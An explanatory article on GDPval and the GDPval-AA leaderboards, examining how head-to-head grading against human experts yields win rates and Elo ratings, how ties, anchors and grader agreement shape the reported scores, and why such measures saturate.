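# Win rates of AI work against human experts, and the limits of the graders

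## How AI work is compared with expert work

In a head-to-head comparison, a grader looks at two pieces of work for the same task and says which is better, or that they are equally good. When one piece comes from an AI model and the other from a human expert, the AI's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. AI companies publish win rates to show how well their models handle professional work, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans.

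The best-known test is GDPval, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced in September 2025. It is named after gross domestic product because its tasks come from occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. At launch, the strongest model matched or beat the expert in just under half of all comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting almost 85% for a newer model, GPT-5.5. That figure includes ties and comes from tidy, self-contained tasks in which the AI had to match one particular expert's attempt, so it does not mean that AI does 85% of office work better than professionals do.

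### Work without an answer key

Many tests of AI have an answer key, and if the questions are multiple choice, a short program can mark them. Professional work can seldom be marked this way. Suppose the manager of a small theatre asks an accountant for next season's budget. The sums are right or wrong, but two good accountants might group the costs differently and set aside different amounts for a bad winter, and both budgets might be usable. No answer key written in advance would cover both. A checklist can help a grader confirm that the budget includes every production, but it is much less help in judging whether the assumptions are sensible or whether the manager can find the number she needs.

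Testers ask someone who knows the trade to compare the AI's work with a human expert's. If the task is to prepare a budget, the finished budget is the deliverable, the work that the person who set the task wanted. The accountant who compares the two budgets is the grader. The expert's budget is the baseline, which the AI's budget has to match or beat. The result is a win for the AI if the grader prefers its budget, a loss if the grader prefers the expert's, and a tie if neither seems better.

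Suppose graders compare AI work with expert work ten times, and the AI wins four comparisons, ties three and loses three. Its win rate is 40%, but its share of wins or ties is 70%. A press release could truthfully present either number as the main result.

Parity is the point at which graders prefer the AI's work and the expert's equally often. In the theatre example, the AI is just past parity, with four wins and three losses. A wins-or-ties score of 50% indicates parity only when there are no ties. An AI with two wins, three ties and five losses also scores 50%, although graders preferred the expert more than twice as often. To identify parity, one can compare wins with losses directly, or count each tie as half a win and look for a score of 50%.

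Some testers report an Elo rating instead. Elo ratings come from chess, where they turn a long record of games into one number per player. Only the gap between two ratings carries information. On the usual chess scale, if one side's rating is higher by d points, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings predict an even match. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Because only gaps matter, somebody has to fix one competitor's rating by decision so that the others have a reference point, and that competitor is the anchor. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a separate ranking that an independent testing firm builds on GDPval, the anchor is an AI model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a rating of 1600. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. If that leaderboard follows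 the chess scale, the gap of 266 points predicts that Claude would take about 82% of the points in comparisons with DeepSeek. It does not place Claude relative to a human accountant, since the anchor is another machine.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

The fullest account of the test is in *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, the OpenAI team that made it. They started with the nine sectors that each supply more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the largest total pay and kept those done mostly on a computer. To identify these, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. At least 60% of an occupation's tasks had to be digital, with more weight given to tasks that were more relevant, important or frequent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified each task as digital or not.

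This produced a list of 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The list includes lawyers, software developers and financial analysts, but also registered nurses, concierges, pharmacists, film editors and private detectives.

OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations through LinkedIn and direct approaches. Candidates needed at least four years of full-time experience and a record of recognition or promotion. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. About one in ten applicants was accepted. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average, and most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour. None of the paper's authors wrote a baseline deliverable or graded any work.

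Each expert wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own deliverable. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster for *GDPval* (2026) includes an example in which the AI acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where incoming members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge must write a standard operating procedure for booking those stays, as a PDF, using one Word file that lists the steps and another that contains screenshots. The document must be easy to follow, carry professional branding and work in print and on a screen.

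The golf-club request is typical of the tasks. The files contain all the facts, and the hard part is selecting and arranging them for a colleague who will have to act on the result, then producing a file in the right format. Other tasks require spreadsheets, slide decks, engineering drawings or short videos, and about two thirds of them need at least one reference file.

Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it from the materials supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks, but only made suggestions. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the prompts and reference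 files for 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the results in the paper come from this public "gold" set.

### How the graders worked

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited other experts from the relevant occupations to grade the work, so a task written by one lawyer went to other lawyers. The grader saw the request, the reference files and the deliverables, which were unlabeled so that the grader wasn't told which came from a person. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the grader then rated the AI's deliverable as better than, as good as, or worse than the expert's. Graders also explained their ratings in writing.

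An AI model's output usually varies between attempts, so a single attempt at a task may be unusually good or bad. The team ran each model three times on every task and gave each of the three deliverables to three graders. That makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. These provide less evidence than 1,980 independent comparisons would, because all nine comparisons for a task use the same request and the same expert deliverable. If that deliverable is weak, the model can benefit in all nine. The result for a single occupation, such as pharmacists, is based on only five tasks.

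The experts needed an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to do one of the 220 tasks themselves. The task writers estimated these times, and other members of their occupation checked and corrected the estimates. A table elsewhere in the paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of five hours for the same tasks, and the paper does not reconcile the two means. Grading took an average of 109 minutes, which the team measured with software that recorded how long each grader spent on a task the first time they saw it.

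Graders spent nearly two hours reading, which is far more care than most tests of AI get, but only about a quarter of the time the work itself took. In that time, a grader can open the spreadsheet, follow the main formulas and check the totals against the source files, but may not have time to rebuild the analysis from scratch.

The grading was also not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left the content and style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who spots such a sign knows which deliverable came from a model, and may mark it down out of suspicion or up out of admiration. The paper does not estimate how often graders guessed correctly, so the scores cannot be corrected for any resulting bias.

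### The first results

The first round covered seven models. Four were OpenAI's own (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5), and the others were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude did best, with 47.6% wins or ties. The first version of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) described this as matching or beating the experts in "just over half" of tasks, which a later version corrected to "just under half". The error was small, but it matters because it implied that Claude had reached parity with the experts. The 47.6% includes ties, so graders preferred the human expert in the other 52.4% of comparisons.

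OpenAI's test ranked a competitor's model first, which is some reassurance that the test was fair. But the team did not run all the models under the same conditions. It ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' consumer apps, partly because those handled files better, and ran OpenAI's models with web search and a tool for executing code.

Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. The models did best on tasks that would take an expert under two hours, and steadily worse as the tasks grew longer. Results also varied by the type of file requested and by sector, with the strongest models coming close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale work.

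When graders preferred the expert's work, the reason they most often gave was that the model had not fully followed instructions. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in almost 8% of its samples and Grok in 6%, compared with less than 2% for Claude and GPT-5. Factual errors were recorded in 2 to 3.5% of samples for the four models in this analysis. These rates include only errors that a grader noticed and thought worth writing down, so an error that all three graders missed would not be counted.

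### How bad were the losses?

A loss is recorded the same way whether the AI's memo was slightly less helpful than the expert's or would have led to a lawsuit. To find out which kind of loss was more common, Patwardhan and colleagues took the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts in the same occupations to rate how bad its deliverables were.

The most frequent rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the deliverable was usable but the human's was stronger. By subtraction, this accounts for a little under half of the ratings. About 29% fell into the two worst categories. Most of those deliverables were unfit for use, for instance because they were incoherent or irrelevant. Raters classed roughly 3% of the losses as "catastrophic", meaning the work would do harm in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

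In the remaining 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's deliverable. This is about what one would expect, given that graders in this test agree with each other 71% of the time. Adding those cases to GPT-5's score would be a mistake, because the raters reviewed only its losses, and reviewing its wins would presumably have overturned some of them too.

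These ratings allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-5's work was unusable or dangerous, which the headline score leaves out. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use or worse, then roughly 18% of all its deliverables were, and close to 2% were dangerous. For a firm considering the model for such tasks, the share of dangerous deliverables may matter more than the win rate.

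The severity ratings are also the only part of the study that measured the size of the gap between the AI's work and the expert's, not just which was better. The experts rated how far GPT-5 fell short when it lost, but they had no matching scale for how much better its work was when it won.

### From win rate to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also used these numbers to estimate how much time a model would save, and the exercise shows how much can hang on the treatment of ties. Imagine an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole job by hand if the draft is not good enough. Let M be the model's working time, R the time for review, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the model's win rate. The expected time is then

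M + R + (1 − w) × H.

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes (M), which makes it 90 times faster than the expert if nobody checks its work. With a review time (R) of 109 minutes, an expert working time (H) of 404 minutes and a win rate (w) of 39.0%, the total comes to about 360 minutes, so an expert who uses GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast as one who works alone. With GPT-4o the expert would have lost time, because most reviews would have ended in rejection.

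The formula assumes that every losing deliverable is discarded, which is too harsh if nearly half of the losses were usable. It also leaves out the damage from rare disasters, as the paper acknowledges. The formula uses 39.0% for w, which the paper defines as the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's deliverable better than the human's. That definition would exclude ties, but the 39.0% very likely includes them. When OpenAI later published separate figures for GPT-5, wins and ties together came to 38.8% and clear wins to 35.5%. Using 35.5% instead lowers the gain in speed from 1.12 to about 1.08. Counting ties as wins makes little difference for GPT-5, which rarely tied, but it would make a much larger difference for its successors.

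### The scores since then

OpenAI has reported GDPval scores in the launch announcements of several later models. The table gives wins or ties and, where OpenAI published it, the win rate.

| Model | Announced | Wins or ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (for comparison) | August 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% |
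| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | not given |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is the most detailed of these announcements. It attributes the 70.9% to "expert human judges" and calls GPT-5.2 the company's first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert. The separate figures support that claim, at least for these tasks. GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of its comparisons, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%, so graders preferred its work about 1.7 times as often as they preferred the expert's.

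Ties also account for more than half of the gain since GPT-5. The combined rate of wins and ties rose by 32 points in a few months, with about 14 points from additional wins and 18 from additional ties. GPT-5 tied in just 3.3% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2 tied in more than a fifth. So for most of the gain, graders stopped preferring the human's work but did not prefer the model's. OpenAI does not explain the increase in ties. The model's work may have become closer in quality to the experts' work, or graders may have changed how they understood the option to call a tie. GPT-5.2 also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked.

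The same page has a third line, labelled "no ties", on which GPT-5.2 Thinking scores 61.0%, Pro 67.6% and GPT-5 37.1%. The label suggests that graders had to choose a winner. All three scores are within a point of the result when each tie counts as half a win, so the ties seem to have split about evenly. This is the easiest published version of the score to read, because 50% means parity, but later announcements unfortunately dropped it.

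GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported a rate of 83.0% wins or ties. Part of the gain over GPT-5.2 may come from the slightly higher reasoning effort OpenAI used for the newer model. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for the standard model and 82.3% for the Pro version. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

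OpenAI reported the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scores without saying who did the grading. It uses human experts as graders, but has also trained an AI grader to imitate them. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the AI grader was not yet reliable enough to replace the experts. Human experts probably still did the grading for the 2026 scores, but this is a guess.

The missing win rates are a more serious loss. A score of 84.9% wins or ties means that graders preferred the expert's work in 15.1% of comparisons, but it doesn't show how many of the rest were ties. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 did, its win rate was about 64%, and graders saw no difference in quality in about a fifth of comparisons. If it tied as rarely as GPT-5, its win rate was about 82%, and graders nearly always had a preference, usually for the model's work.

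Reporting only the combined rate of wins and ties can hide differences between models. The Pro versions cost more and are meant to do better work. GPT-5.2 Pro led the standard model by only 3 points on wins or ties but by 10 on clear wins. GPT-5.5 Pro trails the standard model by 2.6 points on wins or ties. It may be worse at these tasks, or it may win more often and tie less, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, but we can't tell which without the win rates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, takes its GDPval data from a public leaderboard that lists the two measures separately. Epoch's chart shows the win rate by default, which seems better than showing only the combined rate.

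The last headline GDPval figure that is easy to find is the 84.9% from April 2026. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had a section on professional work that included results for workflow automation, computer-aided design and the transcription of string quartets, but not GDPval. OpenAI gave no reason for the omission, which the news site EconoTimes (2026) also noted in an October article about the model's results on a reasoning test. In December 2026, OpenAI's economists published research linking gains on benchmarks to faster growth in business use. Newsroom America's summary of the research has a GDPval tag but gives no new score.

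### What the tasks leave out

GDPval acknowledges that it tests well-defined office work. Each request contains everything the model needs to know. In a separate check, graders described 89% of the tasks in the public set as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life. Working professionals may find that assessment generous, because a good part of their job is often finding out what the client wants, which file is current, and whether a memo is the right response.

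Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where in the files to find certain data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates are not comparable with the headline scores, and GPT-5 is now several generations old. Still, the result suggests that the headline scores would have been lower if the requests had looked more like ordinary emails from a boss.

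The model also has only one attempt. Nobody reads its first draft and asks for changes, and it cannot ask the client questions. Real projects give an AI more chances to make mistakes but also let it correct them, and a single comment from a supervisor might turn many of the "acceptable but subpar" deliverables into good ones.

OpenAI left out tasks that do not fit the format, including physical tasks and those that depend heavily on unwritten know-how, personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. For a nurse or a police supervisor, this leaves only the paperwork. The public set touches on only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the chosen occupations. A high score in an occupation is therefore much weaker evidence of how well AI does the job than of how well it produces some of the job's documents.

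The baseline is the limit that affects the win rate most directly. Each task has one expert deliverable, made by the person who wrote the task. That makes it hard to beat in one respect, because the writer knows the situation from experience, understands what the request is after, and has shaped the task around a familiar kind of work. But it may also be rather easy to beat, because contractors who are paid by the hour, with occasional bonuses for completing more tasks, may not take as much care as they would for a client who might leave. OpenAI's reviewers guarded against poor work, and experts rated the overall quality of the public tasks at 4.47 out of 5 on average, though a good task can still have an expert deliverable that is only decent.

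GDPval's headline scores compare models with experts, not experts with one another, so there is no human score to compare with the 84.9%. A useful baseline would be how often a second lawyer, given the same files and the same seven hours, beat the first. If the two were interchangeable, graders should prefer each equally often. But the first lawyer wrote the task, and the second might lose more often than not for that reason alone. A model at parity with the task writers would then be ahead of the typical expert who is new to the task. If the writers hurried their deliverables, however, a careful second lawyer might beat them most of the time, and a high win rate would show only that the model can outdo a professional's everyday work.

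## Why a win rate runs out at 100%

Suppose two AI systems each prepare the theatre manager's budget. The first system's budget matches the accountant's, except that it includes the cost of storing old sets, which the accountant forgot. The second system's budget also includes that cost, but it uses the bills to show that the theatre pays twice for its heating, and explains how the refund could fund another production. A competent grader prefers both AI budgets to the accountant's. If the same happens on every task, each system has a win rate of 100%.

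A grader's vote records whether the AI's or the expert's work is better, but not by how much. This matters little while the AI still loses often, because better work turns some losses into wins and raises the score. Once the AI wins every comparison, the score stays at 100% however much the work improves. In practice, scores stop rising before 100% because graders make mistakes.

### What an Elo rating adds

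Unlike win rates, Elo ratings have no maximum. They are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength. The odds that A beats B equal A's strength divided by B's, so a competitor with ten times its opponent's strength wins ten comparisons for every one it loses. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The chess formula given earlier follows from this, and the table uses it to convert rating gaps into win rates. The last column gives the average number of losses in 220 comparisons, one for each public GDPval task.

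| Elo gap | Win rate | Losses in 220 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 |
| 100 | 64% | 79 |
| 200 | 76% | 53 |
| 400 | 91% | 20 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.2 |

The first 100 points add 14 percentage points to the win rate, while the step from 800 to 1,200 adds less than one. To get from a win rate p back to a gap, the formula is

gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

When the win rate is near 100%, the estimated Elo lead depends on a handful of verdicts. In 220 comparisons, two losses give a lead of about 815 points, and one loss gives about 935.

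Even a precise Elo gap measures only how reliably one side wins, not how much better its work is. The two imagined systems never lose, so the formula gives neither a finite rating, although the first is better than the accountant only because the accountant forgot a single cost. A third system might produce brilliant budgets four times out of five and leave out a whole production the other time. It would win 80% of its comparisons, a lead of only about 240 points, even though most of its budgets would be far better than the first system's. An AI can therefore gain Elo points by becoming more consistent, without producing anything remarkable.

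### How much a perfect score would prove

Suppose a model won one comparison on each of the 220 public GDPval tasks. If its true chance of losing a comparison is q, the chance of 220 straight wins is (1 − q)^220, which falls to 5% when q is about 1.35%. A perfect record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the model loses at most about 1.35% of comparisons, so its lead is at least roughly 745 Elo points.

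A 100% win rate sets no upper limit on a model's lead. A model 800 points ahead would get a perfect record about one time in nine, and a model 1,200 points ahead would get one about four times in five, so someone who saw only the 100% could not tell the two apart.

This calculation treats the 220 comparisons as independent. Even if all 1,980 of GDPval's comparisons for a model were independent, winning every one would show only that its lead is above about 1,130 points. Each further 400 points takes ten times as many comparisons. To establish a lead of 1,600 points, a model would need to win about 30,000 comparisons without a loss. GDPval's graders spend over an hour on each comparison, so grading them would take one full-time grader at least 15 years.

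### The "no upper limit" claim

Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless list the absence of an "upper limit" among GDPval's advantages over tests that might saturate, with the best models all scoring near the top. They argue that if models begin to beat the human experts nearly every time, OpenAI can use a strong older model as the baseline instead, and replace that model in turn when it becomes too easy to beat.

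Comparing each model with the one before it works for ranking AI systems. Suppose model A beats human work 91% of the time, model B beats A 91% of the time, and model C beats B 91% of the time. Each step is worth 400 points, so C leads human work by 1,200 points, or odds of 1,000 to 1. With 220 independent comparisons at each step, the margin of error on the total lead would be about 140 points either way. If the tester spent all 660 comparisons on C against human work, C would lose less than once on average, and the tester would learn little except that the lead is large.

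Comparing models with each other loses the direct comparison with people. The manager of an accounting firm can make some use of knowing that graders prefer a model's work to an accountant's 85% of the time. Knowing that they prefer it to last spring's model 64% of the time is much less useful to her, unless a chain of comparisons leads back to the accountant. Even then, C's lead of 1,200 points is an inference, since no grader has compared C's work with a person's. So the claim is true of the rankings, but not of the comparison with experts that GDPval became known for.

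### What a chain takes for granted

The chain assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if graders prefer C's work to B's and B's to A's, they also prefer C's to A's. Bradley–Terry makes the stronger assumption that one number per competitor captures all its strengths, so that the gaps between competitors add up.

Chaining win rates can overstate how often a model beats the expert. Suppose one task in eleven asks for a short video, which no AI model in the test can make. Model A beats the expert on all the other tasks, so its win rate is 91%. Model B wins ten of every eleven comparisons with A. Multiplying the two odds of 10 to 1 gives B odds of 100 to 1 against the expert, or a win rate of 99%. But B can't make videos either, so the expert still wins one task in eleven, and B's true win rate cannot exceed 91%.

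Models also differ in what they are good at. In GDPval's first round, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout and GPT-5 for following instructions. If one comparison in a chain mostly reflects layout and the next mostly reflects accuracy, their sum doesn't measure an advantage in either. Preferences could even be circular, if graders preferred A's memo to B's for its accuracy, B's to C's for its appearance, and C's to A's for its brevity.

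A chain also needs graders who can recognize the improvement at each step. Suppose C's contract avoids a legal trap that B's falls into, and the grader doesn't know about the trap. If the contracts are otherwise alike, the grader picks at random and C gets no credit for the better work. A new baseline doesn't help, because the limit is now the grader's knowledge. The outcome could be worse if the grader picked the better-looking contract in such cases. Ratings would then keep rising as models learned to format contracts well, and there would be no sign in the ratings that legal substance no longer affected them.

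### GDPval-AA gets a human anchor

GDPval-AA, the separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, nearly puts the replacement idea into practice. Its AI judges mostly compare one AI's deliverable with another's on the 220 public tasks, and the ratings come from all the comparisons together.

On 3 June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Two weeks later, it launched version 2 (2026), which fixed human performance at 1000, replaced the single AI judge with a rotating panel, and raised the limit from 100 turns per task to 250. Opus 4.8 was now rated 1638 and GPT-5.5 1531. Both ratings had dropped by about 250 points, although neither model had got worse. The gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 121 points to 107.

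With human work rated on the same scale, anyone could convert a model's rating into an implied score against people. The scores below count a tie as half a win.

| | Rating in June 2026 | Lead over human work | Implied score against human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 531 | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 638 | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 818 | 99.1% |

Scores against human work compress the differences between models near the top. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 287 rating points, which predicts a score of about 84% in a direct match, but their implied scores against human work are less than four percentage points apart.

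GPT-5.5 also scored 84.9% wins or ties on GDPval, which measures nearly the same thing as GDPval-AA. The lead this score implies depends on how many of the results were ties. If GPT-5.5 never tied, 84.9% corresponds to a lead of 300 points. If it tied as often as GPT-5.2 did, its score with ties counted as half-wins was about 74%, or a lead of 185 points. GDPval-AA implied a lead of 531 points, and ties cannot explain a difference that large.

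The tests differ in several other ways. AI judges graded GDPval-AA, whereas human experts probably graded GPT-5.5's work on GDPval. Artificial Analysis also ran the models with its own software and tools, which may have suited them better or worse than OpenAI's. Its current method first spreads the comparisons evenly, then favors pairs of models with similar ratings because close matches are the most informative. If the June version worked the same way, most of the evidence for GPT-5.5's lead over people was indirect, coming through a chain of comparisons with weaker models. A few tasks on which experts nearly always win could then have made that lead look larger than it was.

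The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed. For comparing the model with people, 84.9% seems the safer number because it comes from judging the model's work directly against an expert's. The 95.5% is better read as a sign of how far an implied win rate can differ from a measured one.

### The anchor moves to a machine

The human anchor lasted about three months. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had changed the sampling and re-anchored the scale to keep ratings steadier as it added new models. Version 2.1, released later that month, fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. The company's published method describes this change but doesn't explain why it chose an AI as the anchor, or why it chose this one.

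The reason it gave for the earlier change would also make sense here, because an anchor that loses nearly every comparison is hard to place. The information in one comparison is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins, so an even match gives the most information. By the June ratings, a comparison between Claude Fable 5 and human work gave about 1/28 as much information as a comparison between equals. Any error in the position of human work relative to the models would also have shifted all the models' ratings up or down together. An anchor in the middle of the field avoids this problem and has no drawback if the aim is to rank models.

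The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, has no rating for human work, so it doesn't show how models compare with people. The anchor has changed since June, so subtracting 1000 from Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 no longer gives its lead over people. The order of the top models is also uncertain, because the three leaders are within ten points of each other and each has a margin of error of about 25.

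Version 2.1 also changed its statistical model to Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley–Terry that estimates each judge's quality. In the usual form of this model, the rating gap predicts what a reliable judge would prefer, and real judges' verdicts fall closer to 50%. When the leaderboard predicts an 82% win rate, the panel may therefore pick the leader less often than that.

Meanwhile, GDPval-AA was losing its place in the company's main index, which combines several tests into one score. Its weight fell from 20% in June, the largest of any test, to 10% in September. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index but kept its separate leaderboard. The company gave no specific reason. The most likely one is that GDPval's 220 tasks are public, so developers can train models on them. In its announcement, the company stressed that 60% of the new index came from tests with private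 questions or hidden answers, up from 40% in September. Saturation is a less likely reason, because the company said models had saturated two other tests it dropped earlier in the year but did not say this about GDPval-AA.

Ratings on AA-Briefcase, the main test of office work in the new index, are also anchored to an AI model, with GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting fixed at 1000. To fit the ratings into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and caps the result at 1, so any rating of 2500 or more would get full marks. The company says it may adjust this range as models improve, and it will have to if the index is to avoid a ceiling.

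### Stronger experts

Another way to leave room for higher scores is to raise the human standard by comparing the AI's work with the best of ten expert deliverables instead of just one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this divides the AI's odds by ten, provided that the variation in results comes from the experts' work and that someone can pick out the best attempt. GPT-5.5's implied odds against human work in June were 21 to 1. Against the best of ten, they would be about 2 to 1, a win rate of 68%, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement while still comparing the AI with people.

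The drawback is cost. Ten attempts at each of the 220 tasks would take about 14,800 hours of expert time. At $40 an hour, the minimum OpenAI paid, that comes to nearly $600,000, not including grading.

A small accounting study shows how much the choice of human matters. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, hired 12 junior accountants to do four simplified tasks from its own accounting test. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90%, with an average of 37%. GPT-5 scored about 69%, far above the average accountant but well below the best. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, higher than any of the accountants. These tasks can't measure any improvement beyond that, even though they are scored on accuracy rather than by votes. A stronger human baseline stays useful for longer, but models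 can surpass it too.

### Asking by how much

Graders could also say how large the difference is, for instance by choosing between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". This would separate the two imagined systems, because the first would get "slightly better" on every task and the second "much better". It would also reveal a system that wins nine comparisons narrowly and loses the tenth disastrously. Experts in GDPval already rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, and it would not be hard to ask them to rate the size of its wins.

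Graders may not mean the same thing by "better" and "much better". One grader's "much better" may be another's "better", and a lawyer may use the terms differently from a nurse. A grader who has called one model's budget "much better" also has no stronger rating to give if the next model's budget is better still. Margins are still worth collecting, because they would show whether a model with a 90% win rate was winning narrowly or easily. Recording them takes almost no extra time when a grader has already spent an hour or more on the two files.

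### Counting the hours

Time is a more useful measure than win rate. Graders or other experts could estimate how long a professional would need to produce work as good as the AI's. If a professional spends seven hours on a budget but would need 30 to match the AI's version, the difference matters to anyone who pays for accounting.

A win rate doesn't measure how much time an AI saves. In the estimate by Patwardhan and colleagues, the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's work even if they never have to redo it, so they work at most about 3.6 times as fast as an expert who does the whole job alone. A model that only just satisfied the reviewer every time would reach the same figure as a model whose work no expert could equal. In the Mercor study, Claude finished each attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, but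 these times don't show how long an accountant would have needed to get everything right.

Estimates of matching time would be rough, because people are bad at guessing how long their own work will take, and in this case they may not know how to do the work. It would be better to give one group of experts seven hours per task, another 14 and a third 28, and have graders compare the AI's deliverable with each group's work. If the AI won 90% of comparisons with the seven-hour work and 50% with the 28-hour work, its output would be about as good as what an expert can do in three and a half working days.

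The AI might also still win 90% of the time against the 28-hour work. That would mean either that experts cannot reach its standard by spending more time, or that the graders cannot see what the extra time achieved. Having graders compare the experts' 28-hour files with the seven-hour ones would help to tell which. If they cannot reliably prefer an expert's 28-hour budget to a seven-hour one, either the extra 21 hours did not improve the budget or the graders missed the improvement. A closer audit of a few budgets could settle that.

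## How often expert graders agree, and what that does to the score

Experts often disagree even about ordinary work. In GDPval, two experts who judged the same pair of deliverables agreed about 71% of the time. That is better than guesswork, but many verdicts could still be wrong or debatable. If some of those verdicts go against an AI whose work is better, its win rate will be below 100%.

### How GDPval measures agreement

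Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict from the AI's side, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. If two graders give a deliverable the scores H1 and H2, their agreement is

1 − |H1 − H2|.

Overall agreement between expert graders was 70.8%. Each pair of graders scored 1 if they picked the same winner, 0 if they picked opposite winners, and 0.5 if one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The team averaged these scores over every pair of graders for a deliverable, then over all of a model's deliverables. The overall figure leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the team was also testing an AI grader that couldn't handle them.

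Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. If they chose at random between win, tie and loss, they would reach 56%, because a tie always counts as at least half an agreement. Chance agreement also rises when most verdicts go the same way. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 12.5%. Ignoring ties, two graders who each rejected 87.5% of its deliverables at random would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually reject. The same calculation gives 52% for GPT-5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

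Random voting at the models' actual scores would produce about 59% agreement, averaged across the five models with exact published scores. The graders' 71% is about 12 points higher. Comparing it with the 50% expected from coin flips overstates the difference as 21 points.

Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

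A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With 71% observed agreement and 59% expected by chance, kappa is about 0.3. Patwardhan and colleagues decided against kappa and related measures because their graders gave ordered scores, which is a weak reason because weighted versions of kappa handle ordered scores. A better reason for caution is that kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all verdicts go the same way. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct, yet kappa was 0.12.

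### What a perfect AI would score

The simplest way to turn agreement into accuracy is to assume that one deliverable in each pair is truly better, that nobody calls a tie, and that each grader independently picks the better one with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If graders agree 71% of the time, q is about 0.82. The equation also gives 0.18, because graders who are right 18% of the time would agree as often as graders who are right 82% of the time. Choosing 0.82 means assuming that experts are right more than half the time, which seems safe for most tasks.

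An AI whose work was better every time would then win about 82% of comparisons. An AI whose work was worse every time would still win 18%. If the AI's work is truly better on a share t of the tasks, the expected win rate is

0.18 + 0.64 × t.

| Tasks on which the AI's work is truly better | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% |
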